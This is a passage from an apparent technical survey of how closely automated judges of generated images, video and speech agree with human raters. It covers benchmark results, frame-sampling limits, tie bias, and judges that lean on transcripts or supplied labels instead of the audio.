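These studies used general-purpose models as judges, while Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, trained a model specifically to judge images. Their 80 annotators, all with art-school degrees, labelled more than 130,000 images, and at least three annotators reviewed each image. The trained judge marks up to 56 details of an image as a failure, a pass or excellent, and averages the marks into an overall score. Senior experts tested the judge by rating images from 18 generators on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge's ranking had a correlation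 with the experts' ranking of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. On individual criteria, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.92.

These generators were harder to separate, which could explain the lower correlation even if expert training helped. Overall scores for Chinese prompts ranged only from 48 to 65 out of 100, and second, third and fourth place were within 0.4 points of each other. A judge could easily rank generators with such close scores in a different order from the experts.

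### When judges agree with each other

Developers often check an automated judge by comparing its results with those of a second one. The study of cultural values by Lyu and colleagues shows why this can mislead. Three people and three models compared 60 pairs of images, each pair made from one prompt by two generators, and chose which image expressed a value more strongly or answered "about the same". The models saw each pair in both orders, and a model's answer counted only if it was consistent across the two.

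The models agreed with each other more than the people did (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.30), but they agreed less well with the people. Gemini came closest, matching the human majority on only 50% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.30. The other two models matched the majority on 37%, with kappas of 0.14 and 0.12.

Most of the disagreement between people and the models was over ties. The human majority rated 30 of the 60 pairs "about the same", while the model majority rated only 5 that way. On the 30 pairs where people did choose an image, the models chose the same one 22 times. Overall, the models matched the human majority on 23 of the 60 pairs (38%), including only one of the 30 ties.

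Sixty pairs is a small sample, and the question is hard for people too. Gemini's kappa with the human majority was no lower than the average kappa between two annotators, although a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. But the models were consistent with each other because they shared a bias toward reporting differences where people saw none. Adding more models with the same bias would have raised confidence in the result without making it more accurate.

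The same caution applies to *Blending Concepts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 generators on visual metaphors, images that describe one thing by combining it with another. Two judges, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, answered multiple-choice questions about the images, and their rankings of the generators had a correlation of 0.99. The ranking therefore hardly depends on which of the two judges is used, but this does not show that people would rank the generators the same way.

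*MDMR-Bench* likewise recommends checklists over single overall scores, partly because four judges agreed with each other more when they used checklists. Its comparison with people is less decisive because it uses different measures for different tasks. Gemini's overall scores had an alpha of 0.59 with human scores, and its checklist answers had a kappa of 0.64 with the human majority.

System-level figures are Spearman correlations with the human ranking. The figure for Sani and colleagues was calculated from their published averages.

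| Study | Task | Judge | Item-level agreement | System-level agreement | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues, *ImagenWorld* | Ratings from 1 to 5 on four criteria | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Spearman 0.57–0.70 | 0.92 (10 generators) | Spearman 0.50–0.67 |
| *MDMR-Bench* | Yes-or-no checklists | Gemini-3-Pro | 85.3%, kappa 0.64 | – | Alpha 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, *UniGenBench++* | Does the image meet one requirement? | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86%, kappa 0.53 | 0.96 (10 generators) | 94.8%, kappa 0.78 |
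| Same | Same | GPT-5.6 | 87%, kappa 0.56 | 0.96 | Same |
| Same | Same | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76%, kappa 0.21 | 0.90 | Same |
| Li and colleagues, *Qwen-Image-Bench* | Scores for up to 56 details | Qwen3.6-27B with expert training | – | 0.92 Chinese, 0.90 English (18 generators) | – |
| Chen and colleagues, *Blending Concepts* | Multiple-choice questions on metaphors | GPT-5.4 | 81.2% (balanced accuracy) | – | – |
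| Lyu and colleagues | Is a value visible in the image? | Panel of three models | 84.2%, kappa 0.65 | – | Alpha 0.62 |
| Same | Which image shows it more strongly? | Majority of three models | 38%, kappa 0.15 | – | 54%, kappa 0.30 |

### Which questions judges answer well

Judges do best when asked whether a named thing is in the image. Chen and colleagues had five annotators answer multiple-choice questions about 200 images of visual metaphors, and compared the judges' answers with theirs using balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight however common it is. GPT-5.4 scored 88.8% on whether the two halves of the metaphor were recognisable, 84.5% on what the image meant, 76.5% on which part of one thing stood for which part of the other, and 73.9% on how the image combined the two things. In one example, the prompt called for a cigarette casting a shadow shaped like a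 handgun, but several generators merged the two into a single object. Both things are present either way, so a judge has to notice how they relate.

Wang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. They sorted their cases into ten categories of 120 each, five of which show the range:

| Category | Agreement among people (Fleiss' kappa) | Gemini-2.5-Pro with the human majority (Cohen's kappa) |
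|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Attributes, such as colour and number | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Layout | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Relationships between objects | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. Each category has so few cases that small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is large.

Gemini judged layout, meaning where objects stand relative to each other, nearly as well as colour and number, so its difficulty with space does not extend to all judgements of position. It did worse when a requirement involved comparing objects, deciding whether one contained another, or checking several conditions at once.

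Wang and colleagues also assigned a cause to each of Gemini's 168 disagreements with the human majority. Requirements with several conditions or a logical structure accounted for 48, and ambiguous positions, relationships or actions accounted for 41, together 53% of the total. Another 36 involved borderline visual evidence, 22 involved written text, and 21 came from subjective or loosely worded requirements.

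Some of these requirements are unclear. People also disagreed more about relationships and logic, and across the ten categories Gemini's accuracy closely tracked the level of agreement among people (a correlation of 0.97). But ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemini's kappa was 0.14 below people's for style and 0.27 below for logical reasoning.

Judges also miss things more often than they report things people don't see. In Lyu and colleagues' test of whether an image showed evidence of a value, the panel of models reported evidence 202 times, and the human majority agreed with 187 of those reports. But people found evidence in 286 cases, so the panel missed 99 of them. This may help explain why judges are lenient on defects. A question about a missing sheep specifies what to look for, but a judge asked to rate visible flaws has to find the sixth finger or the garbled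 label by itself.

Near-ties pose a different problem because judges can err in either direction. The models in Lyu and colleagues' study almost never called a tie when people did, while the judge in the *GenArena* tests often declared ties where people had a clear preference. A judge's verdict that two images are equally good, or that one is slightly better, is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared the judge's use of ties with people's on similar images.

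## Agreement with people on generated video

A video can be wrong even when every frame looks good. For example, a cup may vanish for a moment, or a door may close before anyone has opened it. Automated judges easily miss such errors, partly because most of them receive only a sample of the frames.

### What sampling misses

Suppose a judge receives r evenly spaced frames per second, and a glitch lasting d seconds begins at a random moment. The chance that at least one frame shows the glitch is r × d, up to 1. At one frame per second, a 0.3-second glitch has a 30% chance of being sampled.

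| Frames per second | Chance of catching a 0.3-second glitch | Chance of catching a 0.1-second glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | 100% | 80% |

Many judges sample only a few frames from each video. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists how many frames nine learned scorers take from a 5.1-second clip. The two versions of UnifiedReward take 8, VideoReward and VideoScore2 take 10, and the original VideoScore takes 48. With 8 frames, the chance that any of them shows a 0.3-second glitch is about 47%.

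Some errors don't appear in any single frame. If a cup jumps from one end of a table to the other, the frames the judge gets from before and after the jump both look normal, so it has to decide whether the cup could have moved that far in the time between them. The cup could have done so in a second, but probably not in an eighth of a second.

Judging more frames takes more computation, and some judges fail when given too many. When Li and colleagues gave the scorer LiFT more than 16 frames, the prompt exceeded its input limit, and LiFT gave every clip the top score.

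### Testing one kind of error at a time

To find out which errors judges notice, Li and colleagues took generated videos and made a worse version of each by changing one thing. They tested the judges on 1,000 pairs for each type of change and had people check 45 pairs of each type. The table shows how often people and four of the judges preferred the original.

| Change | Criterion | People | VideoReward | UnifiedReward-2.0 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
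|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments put in a different order | Motion | 100% | 60.8% | 52.6% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| Frames repeated so that motion stutters | Motion | 93% | 71.6% | 54.3% | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Movement regenerated between fixed frames | Motion | 100% | 84.7% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| One detail of the prompt changed or removed | Fit to the prompt | 98% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
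| Generator given 8 processing steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 73.5% |

The judges came closest to people on visual quality, which a judge can largely assess from single frames. They did worst on reordered clips, where people made no mistakes. VideoReward scored highest of the eleven judges, at 60.8%.

Frame sampling explains only part of this. Li and colleagues gave each judge between 4 and 48 frames, up to the most it could handle. Going from four frames to the maximum raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on stuttering clips, but by only 1.5 points on reordered ones. VideoReward improved the most, reaching 82.3% on stuttering clips and 66.1% on reordered ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost more than six points on reordered clips.

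The sampled frames contain enough information to detect a wrong order. Li and colleagues trained two small scorers on pairs of clips made with the same kinds of changes, using two frames per second. On new prompts, the scorers identified the correctly ordered clip 84.9% and 89.5% of the time. They were trained on this kind of error, so the result doesn't show that they would detect other faults in the sequence of events.

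### Choices between whole videos

Most tests of video judges use choices between complete videos, often from different generators. A widely used one, VideoGen-RewardBench, contains 25,234 pairs made from 4,691 videos, according to *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality, fit to the prompt and overall preference. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), visual quality covers sharpness and visible flaws, while motion quality covers whether movement is smooth, coherent and plausible.

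The table combines overall results from Li and colleagues with results on two of the criteria from *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

| Judge | Overall | Visual quality | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 77.5% | – | – |
| VideoReward | 73.2% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| VisionReward | 69.0% | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| VideoScore2 | 67.7% | 63.0% | 49.7% |
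| RewardVerse | – | 66.0% | 62.3% |

VideoReward has an advantage on this benchmark because its training data came from the same project, and Tang and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound. When they included ties, its accuracy fell to 59.6% on visual quality and 53.8% on fit to the prompt. VideoScore2's 49.7% may understate what it can detect, because it often gave both videos the same score in Li and colleagues' tests. When its scores differed, it was right about the changed prompts 72.5% of the time.

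Neither study reports VideoGen-RewardBench results separately for motion quality, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Across nine scorers, overall accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy on reordered clips. UnifiedReward-2.0 came first on the benchmark but was close to chance on the reordered clips.

A judge can do well on the benchmark by recognising which generator made a video. The benchmark's videos come from 12 generators of very different quality, with the weakest winning 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest 80.9%. Li and colleagues built a predictor that didn't use the videos themselves. For each pair, it chose the video whose generator had won more often against the other generator in the rest of the data. It was right 77.4% of the time, almost the same as the best judge in the table.

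This doesn't prove that the judges work the same way, since better generators do make better videos. But PickScore scores each frame as a separate image, so it doesn't measure motion, and it picked the correctly ordered clip only 45.0% of the time. It was still the most accurate of the eleven judges, at 89.6%, at telling a strong generator's videos from a smaller model's. A high score on VideoGen-RewardBench is therefore reasonable evidence that a judge can separate good generators from bad ones, but weak evidence that it can pick the better of two clips from the same generator.

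### Ratings of single videos

VideoScore2 writes out its reasoning, then rates a video from 1 to 5 on each of visual quality, fit to the prompt and physical plausibility. Its dataset contains 27,168 videos from more than 20 generators. On 500 videos kept out of training, its rating matched the reference rating exactly 44.35% of the time and was within one point of it 90.78% of the time.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that answered 3 every time would be within one point of every rating of 2, 3 or 4. Some of the reference ratings also came partly from a model. While preparing the data, He and colleagues had another model, Claude-4-Sonnet, rate the videos too, and averaged its rating with the human one whenever they differed by two points. This happened with 14% of a sample of 14,853 ratings.

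A general-purpose model's ratings can be too coarse to rank most pairs of videos. When Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write a score from 1 to 5 for each video, its scores averaged 4.75, while people's averaged 3.65. The model gave the two videos in a pair different scores in only 58 of 240 pairs.

They then calculated scores from the probabilities the model assigned to each rating. If a model gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, for example, the score is 4.4 instead of 4. This gave different scores to the two videos in 239 of the 240 pairs, and the number of pairs ranked correctly rose from 54 to 190. The probabilities evidently reflected differences that did not show in the model's written scores.

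### Looking again at suspicious moments

A judge can also concentrate its frames on the parts of a video where they are most needed. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that does this for videos of practical tasks, such as a toy car driving through a maze or two hands untangling cables. A failure in such a video can last only a fraction of a second, for example when the car slips through a wall.

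The evaluator uses a vision-language model, Gemini-3-Flash, in several steps:

1. It looks at the whole clip at two frames per second and rates the task as failed (0), partly done (0.5) or complete (1).
2. It goes through the clip again at four frames per second with a checklist of rules, looking at only ten frames at a time. It notes violations and marks moments that need a closer look.
3. It checks those moments again at eight frames per second.
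4. It merges its notes, so that an error reported twice counts once. A rule broken x times scores 1/(x + 1), and the checklist score is the average over all the rules.

The final score is the completion score multiplied by the checklist score. Suppose the checklist has five rules, and the car passes through walls twice but breaks no other rule. The checklist score is (4 + 1/3) / 5, or about 0.87. If the car gets only partway through the maze, for a completion score of 0.5, the final score is about 0.43. A video in which nothing moves would break few rules, but its completion score would be zero, so its final score would be zero too.

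To check the evaluator, annotators ranked sets of three videos from different generators, which gave more than 1,100 pairs with a clear preference. He and colleagues tested the full design, two versions with a part removed, and three other models at a similar price:

| Version | AUROC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full design with Gemini-3-Flash | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| Without the closer look at suspicious moments | 0.772 | 69.5% |
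| Without the ten-frame windows | 0.753 | 68.3% |
| Full design with GPT-5-mini | 0.690 | 64.3% |
| Full design with Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.624 | 59.1% |
| Full design with Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.478 | 47.9% |

Both techniques seem to help, but it's unclear which helps more, because with about 1,100 pairs each accuracy figure has a standard error of around 1.4 points. The ten-frame windows don't add any frames, so their benefit suggests that the model misses details when it processes many frames at once.

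The choice of model mattered much more. Replacing Gemini-3-Flash lowered accuracy by 9 to 25 points, and the same procedure did no better than chance with Claude-Haiku-4.5. Anyone who uses the evaluator with a different model therefore can't assume the published accuracy still applies.

Even 73.2% may somewhat overstate the agreement. Two annotators ranked each set, and He and colleagues dropped the pairs on which they contradicted each other, which were probably the hardest to judge.

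The closer look also depends on the first pass finding something suspicious. If a car is inside a wall for a tenth of a second, a sample of four frames per second has only a 40% chance of showing it there. If the sample misses it and the frames on either side look normal, the evaluator never returns to that moment.

Accuracy was 80.3% on tasks that require knowing how to use an object, but 69.2% on physics tasks and 69.6% on topology tasks (how things connect or enclose each other, as in a knot). He and colleagues suggest that physical contact and changing connections are hard to follow in sampled frames. Sampling is unlikely to be the whole reason, because accuracy was also 69.2% on tasks about arranging or selecting objects. *FIRM-Video* (2026) also has a model work through a checklist before scoring, to produce training data for other judges.

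### Physical plausibility

A checklist of explicit criteria may help some judges more than others. In Tang and colleagues' tests, adding criteria raised the Pearson correlation between Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores and human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probability-based scores, adding criteria lowered pairwise accuracy from 79.5% to 75.4%, though with only 240 pairs, that drop could be due to chance.

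*Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge its own criteria for physical plausibility. Its method, JudgeFit, first has the judge describe the physical errors it finds in 200 videos. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, groups these descriptions into a few scoring dimensions, such as objects passing through each other. The judge then scores every video on each dimension, and a regression measures how well those scores predict human ratings.

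The second model uses the results to revise the dimensions. It can drop one that doesn't track human ratings, merge two that the judge scores almost identically, or add one for errors that people penalised and the judge missed. JudgeFit keeps a revision only if it improves a combined measure:

J = ρ(all dimensions) + [ρ(all dimensions) − ρ(average score)]

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation with human ratings. The first term rewards agreement with people. The bracketed part rewards dimensions that together predict the ratings better than their plain average does, which discourages criteria that all measure the same general impression of quality. Most of the improvement came within two rounds.

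Cao and colleagues tested 16 vision-language models as judges on 100 other videos. The judges' average correlation with human ratings was 0.239 with a fixed rubric of four broad areas of physics, and 0.274 with dimensions taken from each judge's own descriptions. After revision, it rose to 0.315, 32% higher than with the fixed rubric. All 16 judges improved, and the best, Gemini-3-Flash in its reasoning mode, went from 0.346 to 0.484.

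With 100 test videos, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the smallest gains, such as 0.012 for MiMo-v2.5, mean little on their own. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence, though all the judges were tested on the same videos. The correlations are low even though these judges received whole clips instead of frames chosen in advance. Models that accept video may still sample frames internally.

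The fitted dimensions suggest that judges notice different errors. Fifteen of the 16 sets covered momentum and 15 covered rigidity, but only five covered solid objects passing through each other and two covered buoyancy. Some of these gaps may reflect the videos, since a judge has little chance to describe buoyancy errors if few clips show anything floating. A judge can also cover a concept without judging it well. GLM-4.6V and Gemini-3-Flash, both in reasoning mode, each covered 18 of the 24 concepts, but the correlation with human ratings was 0.163 for GLM-4.6V and 0.484 for Gemini-3-Flash.

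The gain doesn't prove that each judge needs its own rubric. The fitted dimensions had been revised using human ratings of similar videos, but the four broad areas had not. A single shared rubric revised the same way might have done as well. A more direct test would be to give each judge the dimensions fitted to another judge and see whether its agreement with people falls.

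## Agreement with people on generated speech

A synthetic voice can sound clean and still stress the wrong syllable or pause in the middle of a phrase. Whether an automated judge detects such errors depends partly on its type. It may be a MOS predictor, an audio-language model or a speech recogniser, which transcribes the recording so that software can count the words that differ from the script.

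### Errors that MOS predictors miss

In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested which errors affect a judge's score by adding one kind of error at a time to synthetic English speech. They made a voice mispronounce words by giving it altered phonetic spellings, and misplaced its pauses by adding commas ("I dropped my, keys"). For other errors, they edited the finished audio, for example by changing its speed or inserting glitches. Three linguists then marked each recording as correct or faulty on ten aspects of speech. The final set has 860 recordings, split evenly between correct and faulty for each aspect.

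The table shows how closely judges' scores follow the linguists' verdicts, using a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. Because the verdicts have only two values, a MOS predictor can reach only about 0.71, even if it scores every correct recording above every faulty one. The audio-language model Gemini 3.5 Flash rated naturalness as pass or fail, so its maximum is 1. Each row covers between 56 and 128 recordings, and values below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

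| Error | UTMOSv2 | NISQA | Gemini with transcript | Gemini without transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong phonemes (speech sounds) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Stress on the wrong syllable | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Misplaced phrase boundary | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Wrong speaking rate | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Inserted glitches | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

UTMOSv2's 0.39 for speaking rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. For wrong phonemes, it did no better than a coin toss.

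The study tested four MOS predictors, which produce eight scores in total. None of the scores responded reliably to wrong phonemes, misplaced stress or misplaced phrase boundaries. All eight responded to glitches and six to speaking rate, though in both cases one score moved in the wrong direction. Some errors raised scores. For example, Audiobox Aesthetics gave higher production-quality scores when one speaker's voice faded into another's.

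The way the errors were made may explain part of this pattern. Changing the speed of finished audio can leave traces in the signal, so the predictors may have responded to the editing rather than the pace. The mispronounced words came straight from the synthetic voice and sounded clean.

A second experiment gives some support to this explanation. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) also changed the speed of recordings, but put the normal-speed versions through the same processing. Listeners rated speech lower when it was too fast or too slow, while the six predictors' scores showed no pattern as clear.

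The main test used Japanese, in which the pattern of high and low pitch can change a word's meaning. The researchers had a synthetic voice read sentences with some of these patterns reversed, and separately degraded the sound of natural recordings. Fifteen native speakers rated all the samples for naturalness.

| Recording | Listeners | UTMOS | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 3.49 | 3.35 | 4.56 |
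| Natural speech, heavily compressed (16 kbps MP3) | 2.24 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Natural speech, heavily distorted | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Synthetic speech, correct pitch patterns | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.81 |
| Synthetic speech, 10–20% of phrases wrong | 3.19 | 3.43 | 3.74 |
| Synthetic speech, 80–90% of phrases wrong | 2.16 | 3.47 | 3.84 |

Listeners disliked the compressed speech and the speech with mostly wrong pitch patterns about equally. UTMOS gave the compressed speech a much lower score but rated the speech with wrong pitch patterns slightly above natural speech. Listeners' ratings fell by 1.84 points across the three synthetic conditions, but no predictor's average changed by more than 0.1.

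None of the six predictors was trained on Japanese speech, which may partly explain this weakness. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Bamgbose and colleagues found a similar weakness in English. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the training data also contributes, since listeners' ratings in the commonly used datasets don't separate intonation errors from poor sound quality.

The predictors' scores also varied with the pitch of a speaker's voice, although human ratings barely did. Across recordings of 20 people reading the same sentences, the correlation between average pitch and human ratings was −0.06. For five of the six predictors, it was between −0.53 and −0.79, meaning they tended to give deeper voices higher scores. The sixth, whose training data included singing, did the opposite. A developer who compares two systems with different default voices could therefore mistake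 a difference in pitch for a difference in quality.

### Choosing the more natural recording

In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people compare 99,000 pairs of synthetic recordings in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. Their test set contains 1,000 pairs for which all annotators chose the same recording as more natural.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM, majority of ten answers | 79.4% |
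| SpeechJudge-GRM, one answer | 77.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 67.4% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 67.0% |
| Word error rate | 57.9% |
| UTMOS | 53.7% |

SpeechJudge-GRM is an audio-language model further trained on the project's own human choices, which gave it an advantage. The general-purpose models got nearly a third of the pairs wrong, even though the human raters had agreed on every pair. Some labels may be unreliable, because often only two people rated a pair and they could have agreed by chance.

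UTMOS barely beat chance, although its system-level correlation was 0.96 in the study by Huang and colleagues. That study included some very poor systems, while these pairs came from six fairly recent and capable ones, and some pairs came from a single system. ADV, a detector of fake speech, scored 38.3%, so reversing its choices would have beaten every MOS predictor in the test.

Word error rate was at a disadvantage here because Zhang and colleagues had removed pairs whose word error rates differed by 12 percentage points or more. They did this so that obvious mistakes in the words would not decide which recording sounded more natural. The 57.9% is therefore evidence only that small differences in word error rate are a poor guide to naturalness.

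Expressive speech was harder to judge. Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 73.5% of pairs based on ordinary speech and 66.2% of pairs based on emotional, accented, whispered or character voices. Annotators also agreed with each other less often about expressive speech in the full collection.

### Audio-language models as raters

The most favourable result for audio-language models comes from *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Four speech generators each read 20 sentences in specified styles, such as sobbing or stressing a particular word. Four people and two audio-language models then rated the 80 recordings from 1 to 5. Gemini-2.5-Pro's ratings correlated with each person's at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.60 between people and 0.36 for GPT-4o.

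With only 80 recordings, the difference between 0.64 and 0.60 could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favoured Gemini because each of its scores combined five answers, which reduces random variation, while each human score was a single rating.

In a second task, the generators acted out dialogues. People agreed with each other much less on how well the speaking style suited the scene (0.25), and both judges agreed with people slightly more than that. But the judges differed greatly on whether a dialogue could pass for a real conversation. For a generator called Step-Audio, people judged that 25% of the dialogues could, while Gemini put the figure at 1% and GPT-4o at 73%.

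Low agreement between people can make almost any judge look adequate. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three human raters on 209 recordings of customer-support conversations. Gemini's score for speech clarity was within one point of the raters' average 91% of the time. The average human rating was 4.43 out of 5, so a judge that gave every recording a 4 would probably have done about as well. The correlation between Gemini and the raters was 0.08, and the correlation between raters was 0.01.

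Sayyad and colleagues conclude that Gemini could serve as a fourth rater on several criteria. But on speech clarity that standard is very easy to meet, since random scores would also be expected to have a correlation near zero. On audio clarity, the raters' correlation with each other was 0.47 when 57 recordings with deliberate defects were included, but 0.07 on the 152 ordinary conversations alone.

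The defective recordings provide a better test. When Sayyad and colleagues added clipping, a harsh distortion caused by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave, the raters' average score for audio clarity dropped by at least a point on all eight recordings. Gemini's clarity score did not drop that much on any of them. Gemini instead lowered its score for natural prosody on four of the eight, though the raters did not. It apparently detected the distortion but counted it under a different criterion.

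Newer Gemini models have not clearly closed the gap with people. In *SpeechCritic*'s comparisons of English speech with Japanese versions, Gemini-3.1-Pro matched the majority of three listeners on 71.3% of pairs. *SpeechCritic* reports 85.8% for a single listener, but that listener's own vote counted toward the majority. This figure implies that any two listeners agreed on about 72% of pairs. A fourth listener would probably have matched the majority between 72% and 86% of the time, so Gemini is near or just below the bottom of that range.

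Gemini also answered "tie" far less often than listeners did on individual aspects such as emotion and timing (19.8% of the time, compared with 55.1%). Lyu and colleagues found the same bias in models comparing images.

*Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) and *S2S-Arena* (2025) also compared Gemini models with people on individual items:

| Source | Task | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
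|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Does the speech follow a style instruction? | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Pearson 0.64 | Pearson 0.60 |
| Same | Same | GPT-4o | Pearson 0.36 | Same |
| *SpeechCritic* | Which version is better? | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.3% | About 72% |
| *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* | Detecting sound events | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2%, kappa 0.47 | – |
| Same | Naturalness from 1 to 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Pearson 0.55 | – |
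| Same | Expressiveness from 1 to 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Pearson 0.42 | – |
| *S2S-Arena* | Preferences between spoken replies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9%, kappa 0.66 | – |
| Same | Same | Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.2%, kappa 0.47 | – |

In *DRAMA-Eval*, the judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 65% to 73% across six criteria. However, Hu and colleagues gave half credit when only the judge or only the annotator called a tie. Under that rule, a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

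Automated judges again seem to agree with people more closely on rankings of whole systems than on single verdicts. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), which tests how well voices convey and respond to tone, compared an automated judge with people on 416 pairs. The judge's ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Bamgbose and colleagues asked only about naturalness, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected wrong phonemes and misplaced stress with the transcript, but not from the audio alone. When the prompt described all ten aspects of speech, the model's values without a transcript rose to 0.40 for phonemes and 0.44 for stress. Asking for a separate score on each aspect worked badly for other models, and two of the four gave almost every recording full marks on nearly every aspect.

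### Testing whether a judge uses the audio

A judge can agree with people about recorded speech using only a transcript. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), Gemini classified one-minute clips as gibberish or not from their transcripts, while eight people judged the clips by listening. Gemini matched the listeners' majority on 36 of 40 clips, with a kappa of 0.80. The average kappa between two listeners was 0.76.

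Transcripts are a sensible way to detect gibberish, because it usually shows up in the words. But some of the faults in the speaking-style study also showed up in the words, such as when a generator said "sigh" aloud instead of sighing, so a high correlation on such a task does not prove that the judge can assess a voice.

A judge can also predict many human ratings from the prompt alone. Suppose people rate one clip for each of 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, and pass 45 of the easy clips and 15 of the hard ones. A judge that received no audio, but passed all the easy prompts and failed all the hard ones, would agree with people on 80 of the 100 clips. Its kappa would be 0.60, close to the best figures in the table above, but it would be useless for choosing between two clips made from the same prompt.

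A judge's agreement with people does not show whether it uses the audio. Running the judge again without the audio can test this, because any agreement that remains must come from something else.

In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran this test on music, with audio-language models that developers also use to judge speech. Five models rated 2,748 clips from 31 generators, first with the audio and then without it. The table gives the correlations between the models' ratings and experts' ratings of musical quality, and the last column gives the result of a second test.

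| Judge | With audio | Without audio | Quality score depends on the clip played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | Not clearly |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | Not clearly |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | Not clearly |

Replacing the audio with silence gave similar results, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.04. Predicting a clip's rating from people's ratings of other clips made from the same prompt would give a correlation of 0.08. The judges' modest agreement with the experts therefore came mostly from the audio. However, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite work by Foo and colleagues in which audio-language models kept 60–72% of their accuracy on question-answering benchmarks without the audio.

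Passing the first test shows that a judge uses the audio, but not that it uses the right features. For the second test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. A judge's score should then follow the experts' rating of the new clip, not the old one. All five judges passed when rating how well the music matched the prompt, but only two clearly passed when rating quality. Even Qwen3-Omni's quality scores followed the experts' ratings of prompt match more closely than their ratings of quality.

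The judges' ratings also depended on how the instruction was worded. On the full set of clips, Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts' quality ratings ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across wordings.

Some evaluators add a classifier's guess about a speaker's emotion to the judge's prompt. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how this text affects judges in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*. Given the text without audio, five of six judges identified the emotion 80% of the time, the same as the classifier's accuracy. When the judges received the audio with a wrong label, five of the six scored 10% or less. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 47% with audio alone to 10% with the wrong label added.

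False labels did not mislead Gemini-3-Flash when it was asked which language the speaker was using, and it answered correctly every time. Park and colleagues conclude that judges tend to copy a label when they can't easily recognise the attribute from the sound, which is when an evaluator is most likely to provide a label.

### The same words in a different tone

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) designed a test that a judge cannot pass by reading the words. They recorded a synthetic voice saying the same sentence with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge receives one recording and chooses between the replies. A judge that relies on the words alone will be right half the time.

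In a longer version of the test, a user becomes frustrated partway through a conversation with an assistant. The words are the same in both recordings, but the user's tone changes after a different assistant failure in each, and the right reply addresses that failure. The table shows accuracy when the judge was prompted to pay attention to emotion.

| | One sentence | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
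| People (median) | 63% | 90% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 49.2% |
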